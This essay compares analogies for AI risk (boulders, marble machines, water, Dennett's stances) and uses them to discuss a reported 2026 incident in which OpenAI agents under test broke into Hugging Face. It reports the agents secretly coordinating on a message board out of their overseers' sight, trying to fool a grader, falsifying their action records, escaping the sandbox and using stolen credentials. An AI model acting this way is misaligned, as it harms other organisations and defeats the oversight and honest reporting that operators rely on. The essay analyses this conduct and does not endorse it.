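# Comparing AI to boulders, avalanches and marble machines: what the analogies explain and where they fail

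## The comparisons and the incident they are used to explain

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to something familiar, and popular choices include a falling boulder, an avalanche and a marble machine. Some use the boulder to argue that AI can do great damage although nothing in it aims at damage, or at anything else. Others use the avalanche to argue that many small parts, each nearly harmless alone, can set one another moving until nobody can stop the whole. Those who compare AI to a marble machine, in which balls run through tracks, gates and levers, argue that a fixed layout can produce complex behaviour with no mind inside.

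All three comparisons present AI as powerful, meaning that it can cause large effects, but unreliable, meaning that its makers cannot fully predict its behaviour even if it does what they want most of the time. Unreliable does not mean weak, since a system that failed at every task would be easy to predict. Modern AI systems are hard to predict because engineers do not write their behaviour line by line. Engineers train them with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, then run tests to find out how the resulting system behaves.

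Other writers think that boulders and marbles leave out what makes AI systems hard to contain, so they compare AI to people or organisations instead. Both groups use their comparisons to explain an incident from the summer of 2026. During a test, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

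### What an AI agent is

On its own, a language model can only take in text and produce text that continues it. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software tools that turn its text into actions. The loop starts when a person or another program gives the model a task. The model writes some text, which may include a command, such as one to open a file. A surrounding program carries out the command and adds the result to the text that the model has before it. The model continues from there, and the cycle repeats until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI listed the tools that its research set-up typically gave an agent: a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software packages.

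Current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. When an investigator reports that an agent "believed" or "decided" something, the evidence is usually a passage from that reasoning.

A developer can create any number of agents by starting copies of the same trained network. Each copy gets its own task and builds up its own text, and it cannot see what another copy has written unless some channel connects them.

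The word "agent" is a technical label here and does not imply a mind. It also does not imply agency, the capacity to change methods to reach the same goal when circumstances change. A program could run in this kind of loop and repeat one useless command until its budget ran out.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from two August 2026 reports, one by OpenAI and one by three outside researchers. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

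OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Under the instructions, agents could use only the specified flaw, and any other route would count as failure. To find the upper limit of the models' skill, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards in its public products. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the open internet.

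Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. A flaw in a program does not always give an attacker anything useful, and it can be hard to tell whether it does. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. OpenAI got a lower figure using a different measure. In its internal tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. The two figures need not conflict, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had reached the flag and may have counted some tasks as solved that had no permitted solution.

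OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks on the evening of 7 July, and intended that none could communicate with another. Agents with impossible tasks searched their surroundings for some other way to pass. Some noticed that a shared internal service, from which all of them installed software, also showed traces of other agents' activity. On the night of 8 July one agent left a request for help there. Others found it and replied, and 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had put more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there came from the set of 198 unsolved tasks.

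Within hours the agents could work out the flag for any task, and they would have passed if they had simply submitted it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a second program would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, but much of the board's activity over the following days went into getting past it. Some agents tried to replace the target program with an easier one, some worked on falsifying the record of their own actions, and some looked for a way into the grading process. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all of them small-scale trials, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the result would be useful to the others. One of them wrote "Sacrifice rational" at the end of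 its deliberation, after other agents had urged it on.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. The next day agents used such credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to enter the company's production systems, and by the afternoon about 700 agents had joined in. Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of the infrastructure and, by OpenAI's account, downloaded four private code repositories. Many wrote that the attack was not part of their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent reasoned. Another judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but Wijk and colleagues found that such hesitation very rarely changed what the agents did.

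Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July, traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, and announced this on 21 July.

Agents in training had started an earlier board in May by leaving notes for one another in the same shared service. By early July their traffic had overloaded the service, and OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. On 19 July, agents seized administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different internal model and used material that the earlier agents had left behind. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the erasure, in which an agent finds the earlier board, and the 19 July intrusion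 was outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI's own account is the only public source for the intrusion and for most of what happened on the earlier board.

The two reports differ on the agents' main motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues thought it more likely that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers came second. They based this on an AI system's labels of the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of earlier attempts; an agent could be marked as both. When it had to name a single main motive, it chose the scorer for around 60 and solutions or records for roughly 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they add that the two motives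 were often hard to tell apart. The agents' interest in the scorer seems well established, but it is much less certain that it outweighed their interest in answers. Many agents had no clear idea of what they would find and hoped that something useful would turn up.

The investigation has another weakness that bears on the argument over language. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was summarising. They warn that its anecdotes may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, or describe their deceptions too kindly. Some of the humanlike descriptions in the story may therefore have come from the model's summaries rather than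 from human writers.

The same figures soon circulated in essays and newsletters, sometimes with small distortions. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio, who likens a language model to a pinball machine for words, writes that there were 898 tasks, that 198 of them were never solved, that 93 per cent of the discussed tasks came from that set, and that about 95 per cent of the agents came from one internal model. All four numbers match the reports, but the 95 per cent figure applies to the agents in the attack. The internal model accounts for about 90 per cent (1,074) of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had touched the message board. Salvaggio overstates two other points. OpenAI disabled certain safeguards, not all of them, and the 1,200 agents were runs of two models, not one.

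### The dispute over the word "civilization"

On 29 August, three days after the METR report, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) retold the incident in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* for readers unlikely to read two long technical documents. He described three secret AI civilizations, each rising from the ashes of the last. He compared the agent that started the July board to Philip of Macedon, and the agent that took over its work to Alexander the Great. In his account, the agents grew desperate, then "giddy with excitement" when they found one another. He suggested that the first hours had probably felt to them like a week of banging their heads against a wall.

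The record supports parts of this. The division into three follows real breaks in the events, which were the erasure of the first board, the end of the Hugging Face attack, and the intrusion of 19 July. There was also some inheritance, because the internal model had trained while the first board was in use. The agents themselves used the word "collective", and Wijk and colleagues quote one that wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". That exclamation shows what the agent wrote, but neither report offers evidence that the agents felt anything, or that an hour of computing was like a week to anyone.

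The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied on 30 August that the account was "dangerously misleading". Seth rejected Patel's verbs, writing that agents do not feel emotions, assume, think, want or figure things out, and that they cannot die because they were never alive. Patel had mentioned a debate over whether some agents had truly sacrificed themselves for the group or merely had nothing left to lose. Seth answered that neither was true because agents follow their code, "just as water finds its way down a slope". Seth argued that the choice of words matters because human language for agents draws attention away from OpenAI's lax containment, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

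The next day the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprinted the core of Seth's reply and backed it. He applied to Patel's essay a remark Douglas Hofstadter once made about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that good ideas and crazy ones can be so thoroughly blended that a reader cannot separate them. Marcus granted that the essay was well written and compelling, but held that this made the mixture worse.

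Seth and Marcus objected to what Patel implied about the agents' inner life, while other critics were concerned about where blame and regulation would fall. Gizmodo quoted the economist Christian Catalini, who wrote that the model "did not want to escape" and told readers to look at the race between AI companies, in which security gets in the way of the strongest incentive. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya expected people to use the essay to argue against openly available AI models. A person could share these concerns and still think that Patel had described the agents' behaviour correctly.

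Patel also had defenders. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who had helped research the essay, told Axios that the agents are not human but that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without human terms. He compared earlier cheating by AI systems to students peeking at an answer sheet, and this incident to a whole class plotting to break into the teacher's office. Fortune (2026) accepted that OpenAI's accountability should stay in view but judged that the human language helped non-experts understand the attack. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

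The deflationary reading outlasted the quarrel. In late October the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents had not been "hacking". He held that OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly and that they had followed a logical path to an outside server. He is right about OpenAI's controls, but his account of the agents' behaviour is hard to reconcile with the record, in which agents took over another company's production systems with other people's credentials and wrote that they had no authorisation to do so. Someone who denies that the agents had minds can still call this a hack, just as they can call a rockfall destructive.

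### Source, target and the three kinds of analogy

An analogy is a claim that two things share a structure, so that what is true of one gives reason to expect the same of the other. The familiar thing is called the source, and the thing that needs explaining is called the target. In Seth's sentence, the source is water on a slope and the target is OpenAI's agents.

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse named the parts of such a comparison. The positive analogy is the set of features that source and target share, the negative analogy is the set they do not share, and the neutral analogy is the set that nobody has yet sorted into either group. Hesse's own example was the physics of gases, in which scientists treated molecules as tiny billiard balls. Molecules move and collide as the balls do, but unlike the balls they have no colour. Physicists could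 learn something new from the comparison because its neutral features suggested what to test next.

The same division applies when an alarm clock is compared to a rooster. Suppose someone who keeps chickens but has never seen an alarm clock is told that it is like a rooster. The positive analogy is that both make a loud noise in the early morning and wake people. The negative analogy is that the clock doesn't eat or have feathers. The newcomer doesn't yet know whether the clock, like a rooster, will make the noise again the next morning if nobody touches it, so that belongs to the neutral analogy. Some clocks need setting every evening, so a newcomer who assumes the similarity holds may oversleep.

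A long list of resemblances is therefore weak support for an analogy. The shared features need to be the ones that produce the behaviour in question. The clock and the rooster could be alike in twenty respects, and the newcomer would still be late for work if they differed in the one that the prediction depended on. Likewise, a difference weakens an analogy only if it affects the behaviour in question. AI systems are not made of stone, but this doesn't weaken the boulder comparison because nobody bases a conclusion on the boulder's material.

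### Three ways to predict a clock or an agent

Hesse's terms help sort the features of a comparison, but they don't help predict what a thing will do next, which is what much of the quarrel between Patel and Seth was about. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for prediction, which he called stances and set out at length in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). The alarm clock can illustrate these too.

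Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics. Someone who knows the tension of the clock's spring and the size of every gear can calculate when the hammer will strike the bell. The design stance is quicker because one simply assumes that the thing will do what its maker built it to do. An owner who sets the alarm for seven expects it to ring at seven, without needing to know whether the clock contains a spring or a quartz crystal. This assumption fails when the clock is broken, and the repairer then has to return to the physics. Taking the intentional stance means ascribing beliefs and goals to the thing and asking what it would be rational for it to do. One might say that the clock "believes" it is seven and "wants" to wake its owner.

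The intentional stance adds nothing to the design stance when the system is a clock. Dennett's standard example of a system where it does help was a chess computer. A player can't work through the computer's circuits or code during a game, and does best to assume that it knows the rules and aims to win. The player can assume this without taking a view on whether the computer feels anything. Dennett also held that having beliefs amounts to little more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. Many philosophers reject that claim, and Seth's reply to Patel is incompatible with it, because Seth denied that the agents want or think as flatly as he denied that they feel.

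Each stance can be tried on the July incident. The physical stance is available in principle. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) points out that a model's true language is matrix multiplication and that it communicates in English because of how developers build it. But nobody can forecast a week of behaviour by 1,200 agents by following the multiplications. The design stance clearly failed, because the agents turned a service OpenAI had provided for installing software into a message board.

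The intentional stance better explains why the agents put days of work into evading a check that OpenAI never ran, which is the strangest fact in the record. A complete description of the real scorer would not explain that work. It makes sense if we ascribe to the agents the aim of passing and a false belief about how the scoring worked. A defender of Seth can restate this without mental terms by saying that the agents' running text contained sentences about a check, and that training had made certain continuations likely after such sentences. The restatement is accurate, but it doesn't specify which continuations were likely. In practice, people work that out by asking what someone who believed those sentences would do next.

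None of this shows that the water comparison is wrong. If Seth is right that agents have no experience, its positive analogy includes the feature Seth cared about most, which is that water reaches the valley without wanting to. Its negative analogy includes the agents' written reasoning and sharing of findings, which have no counterpart in a stream. For most readers of the exchange, the neutral analogy included how the agents behave when somebody closes the route they were taking.

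## The view that AI is dangerous the way a boulder is: power without a mind

When a boulder breaks loose above a village, the danger depends on how heavy it is, how far it will fall and whether houses stand in its path. The boulder wants nothing, but knowing this doesn't make the villagers any safer. Many people who worry about AI reason in the same way. They accept that AI systems may have no feelings or wishes, and some insist that they have none, but they don't see this as a reason to worry less.

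### The argument from unguided power

Unguided power is the capacity to cause large effects without aiming at them. The argument that it can be dangerous starts from the premise that a thing does harm when it is powerful enough to do damage and people or property are exposed to it. The second premise is that both conditions can hold without any intent on the thing's part. If both premises are true, doubts about whether machines have minds are no reason to think AI is safe. Anyone who calls an AI system safe has to show that it is too weak to do serious damage, or that something keeps it away from whatever it could damage.

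Injury researchers have long worked on this basis. William Haddon, a physician who once led the US highway safety agency, set out the idea in a 1973 paper. Runyan and Baker (2009) explain in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* that Haddon held that injury occurs when energy reaches the body in amounts or at rates the body cannot withstand. A similar definition in *GIS and Injury Prevention and Control* covers "unintentional or intentional" exposure to energy. A rock that strikes at a given speed does the same damage whether somebody threw it or it slipped off a ledge.

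Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI catastrophe would not require a conscious or hostile system, because a system's effects depend on what it can do, which actions it is allowed to take, who is using it and what safeguards surround it. In their account, exposure matters as much as power, because a system needs some channel to affect the outside world, such as a software tool or a person who acts on its advice. Two copies of the same model can therefore carry very different risks if only one has such a channel.

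The argument is aimed at people who think AI can't be dangerous because it has no mind. Mind Matters (2025), for example, said there is "actually nobody home" in an AI system, and called the fear that one has or could develop a mind wishful thinking at best. The article attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. But their case does not depend on AI being conscious. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, on the book's website, they point out that the book is about machine intelligence and does not discuss machine consciousness.

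The argument shows only that lacking a mind doesn't make AI safe. A pebble has no mind either, so concluding that AI is dangerous requires separate evidence that AI systems are more like boulders than pebbles.

### How engineers would size a barrier

The attraction of the boulder is that its danger can be worked out on the back of an envelope. Take a boulder with a mass of 10 tonnes that falls 100 metres. Its energy at the bottom is its mass times the acceleration due to gravity times the height of the fall:

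E = mgh = 10,000 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 100 m ≈ 9.8 million joules

This is about the energy of a 40-tonne lorry travelling at 80 kilometres an hour. The boulder would be moving at about 160 kilometres an hour. A real boulder loses some of its energy to the slope as it bounces and rolls, so the figure for free fall is an upper limit.

To stop the boulder, a barrier has to absorb this energy. The average force on the barrier is the energy divided by the distance the boulder travels while stopping. If a steel net stretches by 5 metres, the force is about 2 million newtons, roughly the weight of 200 tonnes. A stiff wall that yields by only half a metre has to withstand ten times as much, which is why a net that stretches can do better than a wall that looks stronger. A cautious designer might add a 50% margin and order a net that can absorb 14.7 million joules. The net also has to be in the boulder's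 path and reach higher than the boulder bounces.

The calculation for a boulder uses its mass, height and distance, and includes no term for intent. If the mass estimate is 10 per cent too low, the energy is about 11 per cent higher than expected, which the safety margin covers.

### Water, a rocket, a worm and a death ray

Seth's comparison of agents to water on a slope is a similar analogy, and Seth did not mean it as reassurance. In the reply that Marcus reprinted, Seth first said that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things", which showed a need to massively improve testing and sandboxing. Before the incident, Seth had argued in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness probably belongs to living things rather than to computation, and had also called AI a breaking wave and "potentially a tsunami". Seth worries about belief in machine minds partly for safety reasons,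 because people who gave AI systems rights might be unable to turn them off. The columnist Parmy Olson took a similar line on the July incident in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), locating the real danger in inadequate safeguards.

A reader's comment on *Metaphors for AI and why I don’t like them*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers an analogy closer to the boulder. It retells an urban legend in which somebody straps a rocket, of the kind that helps heavy aircraft take off, to a car and crashes into a cliff. The commenter writes that the rocket is "not trying to kill you" and is not trying to spare you either, but you will die if you are in its path. The commenter compares the rocket to an AI that maximises some quantity using every means available to it. The comparison is weaker here, because the rocket had only one means and burned until its fuel ran out.

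The technology writer Azeem Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, sees the Hugging Face attack as the same sort of event as the Morris worm of 1988, with more capable software. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another through weaknesses in their security. Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, uploaded his to a computer at MIT on 2 November 1988. Azhar reports that within a day it had infected some 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Many collapsed under the load, and some institutions disconnected themselves for days. The Hugging Face attack did limited harm, but Azhar regards it as a proof of concept for a risk that does not depend on whether AI models have agency, volition or consciousness.

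The worm is a better precedent than the boulder in one respect. It spread by copying itself, so its effects outgrew the small program that Morris had uploaded, and nobody had to credit it with a mind to explain why the computers stopped working. But Morris had written its methods in advance, and it could not invent a new one when somebody fixed the weaknesses it relied on. Azhar says today's systems are more worrying because they can search and recombine human knowledge about networks and software, and act on it with "something akin to discretion". The worm is good evidence that mindless software can do widespread damage, but we cannot learn from it how much worse the damage becomes once software can work out for itself how to break into computers.

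*Poorly-Aimed Death Rays*, another LessWrong post, presents the most extreme version. It argues against the hope that AI would be safe if engineers could just make it a tool without a will of its own. In its thought experiment, an engineer's employer wants to destroy Jupiter with a beam fired from a cavern under a volcano. The beam comes from a crystal. Poking the crystal harder makes the beam enormously more powerful, but also changes its direction in ways that nobody fully understands. If the beam even grazes the tunnel wall, the Earth explodes.

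The engineer tries the obvious precautions. Low-power experiments let the engineer predict the beam's direction with 97 per cent confidence, but at full power the remaining error destroys the Earth. Shielding on the walls fails, and an off switch is useless because the beam kills the engineer before the engineer can perceive the misfire. The engineer tries several beams whose errors should cancel out, but they don't quite cancel. The engineer also performs an exorcism that banishes the demons infesting the crystal, but the problem of aiming the beam remains. The exorcism seems to mock people who think that removing an AI's wishes would remove the danger.

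The story assumes that any error is fatal, which already implies that no precaution can work. The post's author concedes that a reader may doubt whether slightly misaimed AI would be fatal. With the boulder, by contrast, small errors in the calculation have small consequences. One commenter under *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* replied that an AI without volition would be "incomparably safer", since its makers could proceed slowly, build in stopping points and examine its proposed outputs before acting on them. This seems right if the system waits for approval, but an agent that can run commands by itself may have finished before anyone looks.

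Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* gives a less fanciful version of the aiming problem, comparing AI to a genie that grants a wish as worded and leaves the wisher to regret the wording. Politicians and chief executives have long set goals and then been surprised by the results. AI grants the wish faster, and fewer people have to agree first. On this view, poor aim is dangerous even without a beam that can destroy a planet, because the people who would once have objected to an order are no longer needed to carry it out.

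### What the picture recommends

Haddon's 1973 paper listed ten ways to interrupt an injury, and several of them apply easily to AI. The first is to prevent the build-up of energy. The fifth is to separate the energy from people in space or time. For example, the authorities evacuated the Bikini islanders before nuclear tests, and pavements separate pedestrians from traffic.

For AI, preventing the build-up means limiting scale. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants governments to outlaw large swarms of agents. He thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten, and notes that OpenAI had recently set about 10,000 to work on a mathematics problem. Distance means keeping agents away from systems that matter, as OpenAI's sandboxes should have done in July. A barrier can be as simple as a restricted permission. In Sienicki and Sienicki's example, an agent can read a database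 but cannot alter it directly, whatever it outputs. They warn that harm could still come through a person who trusts the agent's advice or a second system with wider permissions.

None of these measures relies on good intentions. Runyan and Baker note that most of Haddon's strategies protect people by changing their surroundings, without requiring them to do anything, and that these tend to work better than efforts to change behaviour. The July incident supports the same preference for AI. OpenAI's instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw, but many looked for other routes anyway. A sandbox without the gap in the shared service would have prevented the message board whether or not the agents followed their instructions.

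This view can also support a fairly calm conclusion. *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (Gyges, 2026) argues that people can simply unplug an AI system, since it needs electricity, hardware and constant human maintenance. The remaining danger is AI that somebody forgot to turn off or failed to watch, and the remedy is the kind of supervision that airlines, banks and power plants already have. This is consistent with the argument from unguided power, because the reassurance comes from the barriers and not from the absence of a mind. Gyges's argument is weakest on the quality of the supervision. People need to know which system to unplug, and in July OpenAI did not trace the break-in to its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Gyges replies that companies have watched their systems more closely since then, but if Davenport is right about how many agents people can follow, closer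 watching will not be enough for the largest swarms.

### Where the boulder misleads

An engineer can calculate a boulder's path from the shape of the slope. Developers cannot calculate what an AI agent will do in this way, and they find out by testing it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that tests before release cannot guarantee to reveal every dangerous behaviour, particularly when the conditions of use differ from those of the test.

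The boulder can also never deliver more than the 9.8 million joules it starts with, however long it rolls. The July agents began with a command line inside a sandbox, and within four days some of them had administrator-level access at another company. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that AI systems have no agency, that their makers set their purposes from outside, and that even the high-frequency trading crashes of 2012 came from complex randomness or error. That may be a reasonable description of a trading crash, and it supports the claim that software without intentions can do serious damage. But engineers who call the agents' behaviour an error still have to plan for software that obtains new passwords as it runs.

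This difference matters because some of the best-known arguments about AI catastrophe depend on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), accepts that systems which do not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but argues that the harm is "more easily limited by the power they already have" and that such systems won't try to keep that power when people move to stop them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes three "pillars of agency", one of which is goal-directedness, and claims that a system needs all three to pose the dangers the paper is concerned with. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) identifies a cluster of properties, including planning and the pursuit of goals, that might make a system dangerous regardless of its operator and setting. If these works are right, an AI system that was like a boulder would be among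 the less dangerous ones.

These works do not refute the argument from unguided power, because the agency they describe is a matter of behaviour, and a system could have it without feeling anything. Not every disaster requires agency, either. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, and that a company can cause harm through careless deployment. But the works show that "no mind" and "no aim" are separate claims. A boulder has neither a mind nor an aim, so it cannot help anyone think about a system that has an aim but no mind.

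The July agents read the paper about their own test and changed their plans because of it, whereas a warning sign has no effect on a boulder's path. Formal tests of agency are needed to determine whether the agents' response counts as working around obstacles in the full sense.

Finally, AI differs from a boulder in that people keep improving it. If the boulder above the village grew 10 per cent heavier every month, the same net, with its margin of one half, would hold for four months and fail in the fifth. Azhar expects the capability behind the Hugging Face attack to cost a tenth as much within a year or two, and perhaps to run on any device. He already runs a compressed model in 8 gigabytes of memory on his own computer, and rates it above a leading commercial model of a year earlier. AI systems also contribute to the improvement. Sienicki and Sienicki cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind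 system that improved some of the components used to train AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "capability–control gap" for the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can keep under control. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They add that a widening gap need not mean disaster, since the safeguards may still have some margin left, as the net did for four months. They also admit that neither capability nor control has an agreed unit. The village engineer could predict that the net's margin would run out in the fifth month because joules measure both the boulder's energy and how much the net can absorb. An AI developer has to decide whether a safeguard is still strong enough without a common unit for the safeguard and the system it contains.

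### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the boulder analogy can answer these objections by saying that they use it only to show that something can be dangerous without malice. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the boulder's path is calculable or its energy fixed. The LessWrong post *AI as a natural disaster* openly presents its own illustration as a teaching aid for newcomers. It argues that early talk of agency leads them to ask why an AI would hate them, and then to conclude that it wouldn't. It recommends starting with capability instead and putting the burden of proof on whoever says that a very capable system is safe.

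The post illustrates this view with a book that contains an accurate plan for taking over the world. The book has no author because it comes from an imaginary library of every possible book, yet people still wouldn't want it left where anyone could read it. It is a good example of power without a mind, but it does nothing until a reader, who does have aims, carries out the plan.

Other writers describe an AI that is dangerous without malice but still has a goal. *But why would the AI kill us?* begins its answer with Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that consumes everything on Earth to make paperclips. In *Domination*, Butterick takes this example to show that AI risk is separate from AI agency, by which he means something like evil sentience. But the paperclip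 AI does have agency in the sense that it changes its methods to reach the same goal, and it is far harder to stop than a boulder, though no more malicious.

The defenders' reply therefore succeeds, but someone who uses the boulder only to make the point about malice cannot also use it to decide what kind of barrier to build, because that decision depends on the features the reply sets aside. The tiger in the title of Haddon's earlier paper on preventing injuries, *On the escape of tigers*, illustrates what is missing. A net against falling rock can end where the rock's path ends, but a cage has to close on every side because the tiger will walk along the bars until it finds a gap.

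## The view that AI is a machine whose layout decides where the marbles go

Unlike the hillside a boulder rolls down, a marble machine has a designer, who chose the position of every ramp and gate. If a marble lands in the wrong tray, it makes sense to inspect the track. People who compare AI to such a machine want investigators to examine an AI system's design in the same way when it causes harm. They accept that the system's behaviour can be complex and surprising, but they trace it back to its makers' choices and see little point in asking what the system wanted.

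### Salvaggio's pinball machine

In an essay on the July incident in Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio wrote that people who design language models are "building a pinball machine for words", in which levers bounce "the steel ball of language" against other levers. In this analogy, the ball is language, each agent is a run of the whole machine, and the engineers have to know how its levers affect one another and the people pulling them. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, links to the essay but treats it as a model of AIs as "steel balls bouncing around", which is a weaker idea because a steel ball has no inner workings to study.

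Training shapes the levers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, engineers give a model questions whose answers a program can check, then reward the wording that reliably leads to correct answers. Salvaggio says this training favours words such as "perhaps" and "maybe", which leave many ways for the text to continue, over words such as "nope" and "goodbye", which end it.

Suppose a model gets stuck on a hard problem 1,000 times. In 800 attempts it writes "nope" and gives up. In the other 200 it writes "perhaps" and tries something else, and 60 of those end in a correct answer. Giving up never earns a reward and trying something else sometimes does, so training makes "perhaps" more likely at that point. After enough rounds the model almost always carries on. Salvaggio thinks the habit then spreads to questions that have no checkable answer, such as whether to go to the barbershop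 today or tomorrow.

He explains the July incident in the same way. The note that started the chain contained the word "perhaps", followed by the suggestion that the answer might be online, and the model continued from there. He doesn't think a separate reasoning process lay behind the words: "The language does not emerge from that reasoning, it is the reasoning." He also finds the note-passing unsurprising, since OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate.

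This explains a good deal. A model trained to keep going will probably do so even when its task is impossible, and Salvaggio is surely right that anyone who trains a model to find weaknesses in software should expect it to find them. But he offered the explanation after the event, and OpenAI did not foresee what its agents would do, even though it had chosen the training, the tasks and the safeguards.

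### The case against "radical intentionalists"

Two weeks later, Salvaggio's *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (2026) restated the argument in Dennett's terms. Salvaggio uses "radical intentionalist" for someone who thinks that the intentional stance gives the only explanation worth pursuing, and that people can no longer predict an AI system from its designers' decisions. He believes this attitude dominates the AI industry and finds it strange in people who are designing the product. He also suspects that the industry's slogan "grown, not built" helps it avoid blame.

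Salvaggio's example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic because he feared an AI catastrophe. Coxon described the Hugging Face break-in as "part of a general strategy" by the models to understand how they would be graded. He also warned that competition was leading companies to abandon safety protocols. Salvaggio finds it telling that Coxon still described the model as an independent actor and did not ask how the same competition had shaped it.

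The essay is more moderate than its title. Salvaggio says he often uses the intentional stance, and that what a model is trying to do "can be a genuinely useful question". The design stance then shows where the "trying" came from. He also criticises people who apply the design stance too strictly, by treating a language model as completely predictable or by dismissing its text as meaningless. A machine whose text opens applications or runs code has acted on the world, whether or not it intended anything. In his view, designers do not control every output, but they set the range of possible outputs and the conditions under which the system may act.

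These concessions put Salvaggio closer to Dennett than to Seth. They also make it hard to say who the radical intentionalists are. Coxon's remark about strategy describes what the models were doing, and somebody could accept it and then ask which training produced the strategy. Salvaggio most firmly rejects the further step of reading a model's text as evidence of somebody with beliefs. He was still arguing against the story of an all-powerful AI in late November, in Tech Won't Save Us' *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026).

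### Plot extenders and normal technology

Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) calls language models "plot extenders" because they continue a storyline already under way in their text. It compares them to a chess engine, which has a fixed goal, is only given legal positions, and never recognizes that a game was pointless. People whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether those plans still make sense. Archer and Suhendra argue that a language model cannot do this, because it cannot experience its own plot as absurd. In their view, an AI that seems to go rogue has reached the limit of its general intelligence.

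Much of what happened in July fits this description, because the agents continued a storyline about passing a test. The agent that refused to join the attack fits it less well. Archer and Suhendra could say that it was merely continuing another familiar plot about a cautious assistant, but then it is unclear what behaviour would count against their theory.

Archer and Suhendra also see a contradiction in fearing a general intelligence that is too literal-minded to question an absurd command. The contradiction disappears if the feared system is not generally intelligent in their demanding sense. The July agents could break into a company but mostly could not drop a hopeless task, and that combination is dangerous whether or not it counts as general intelligence. They accept that such systems pose risks.

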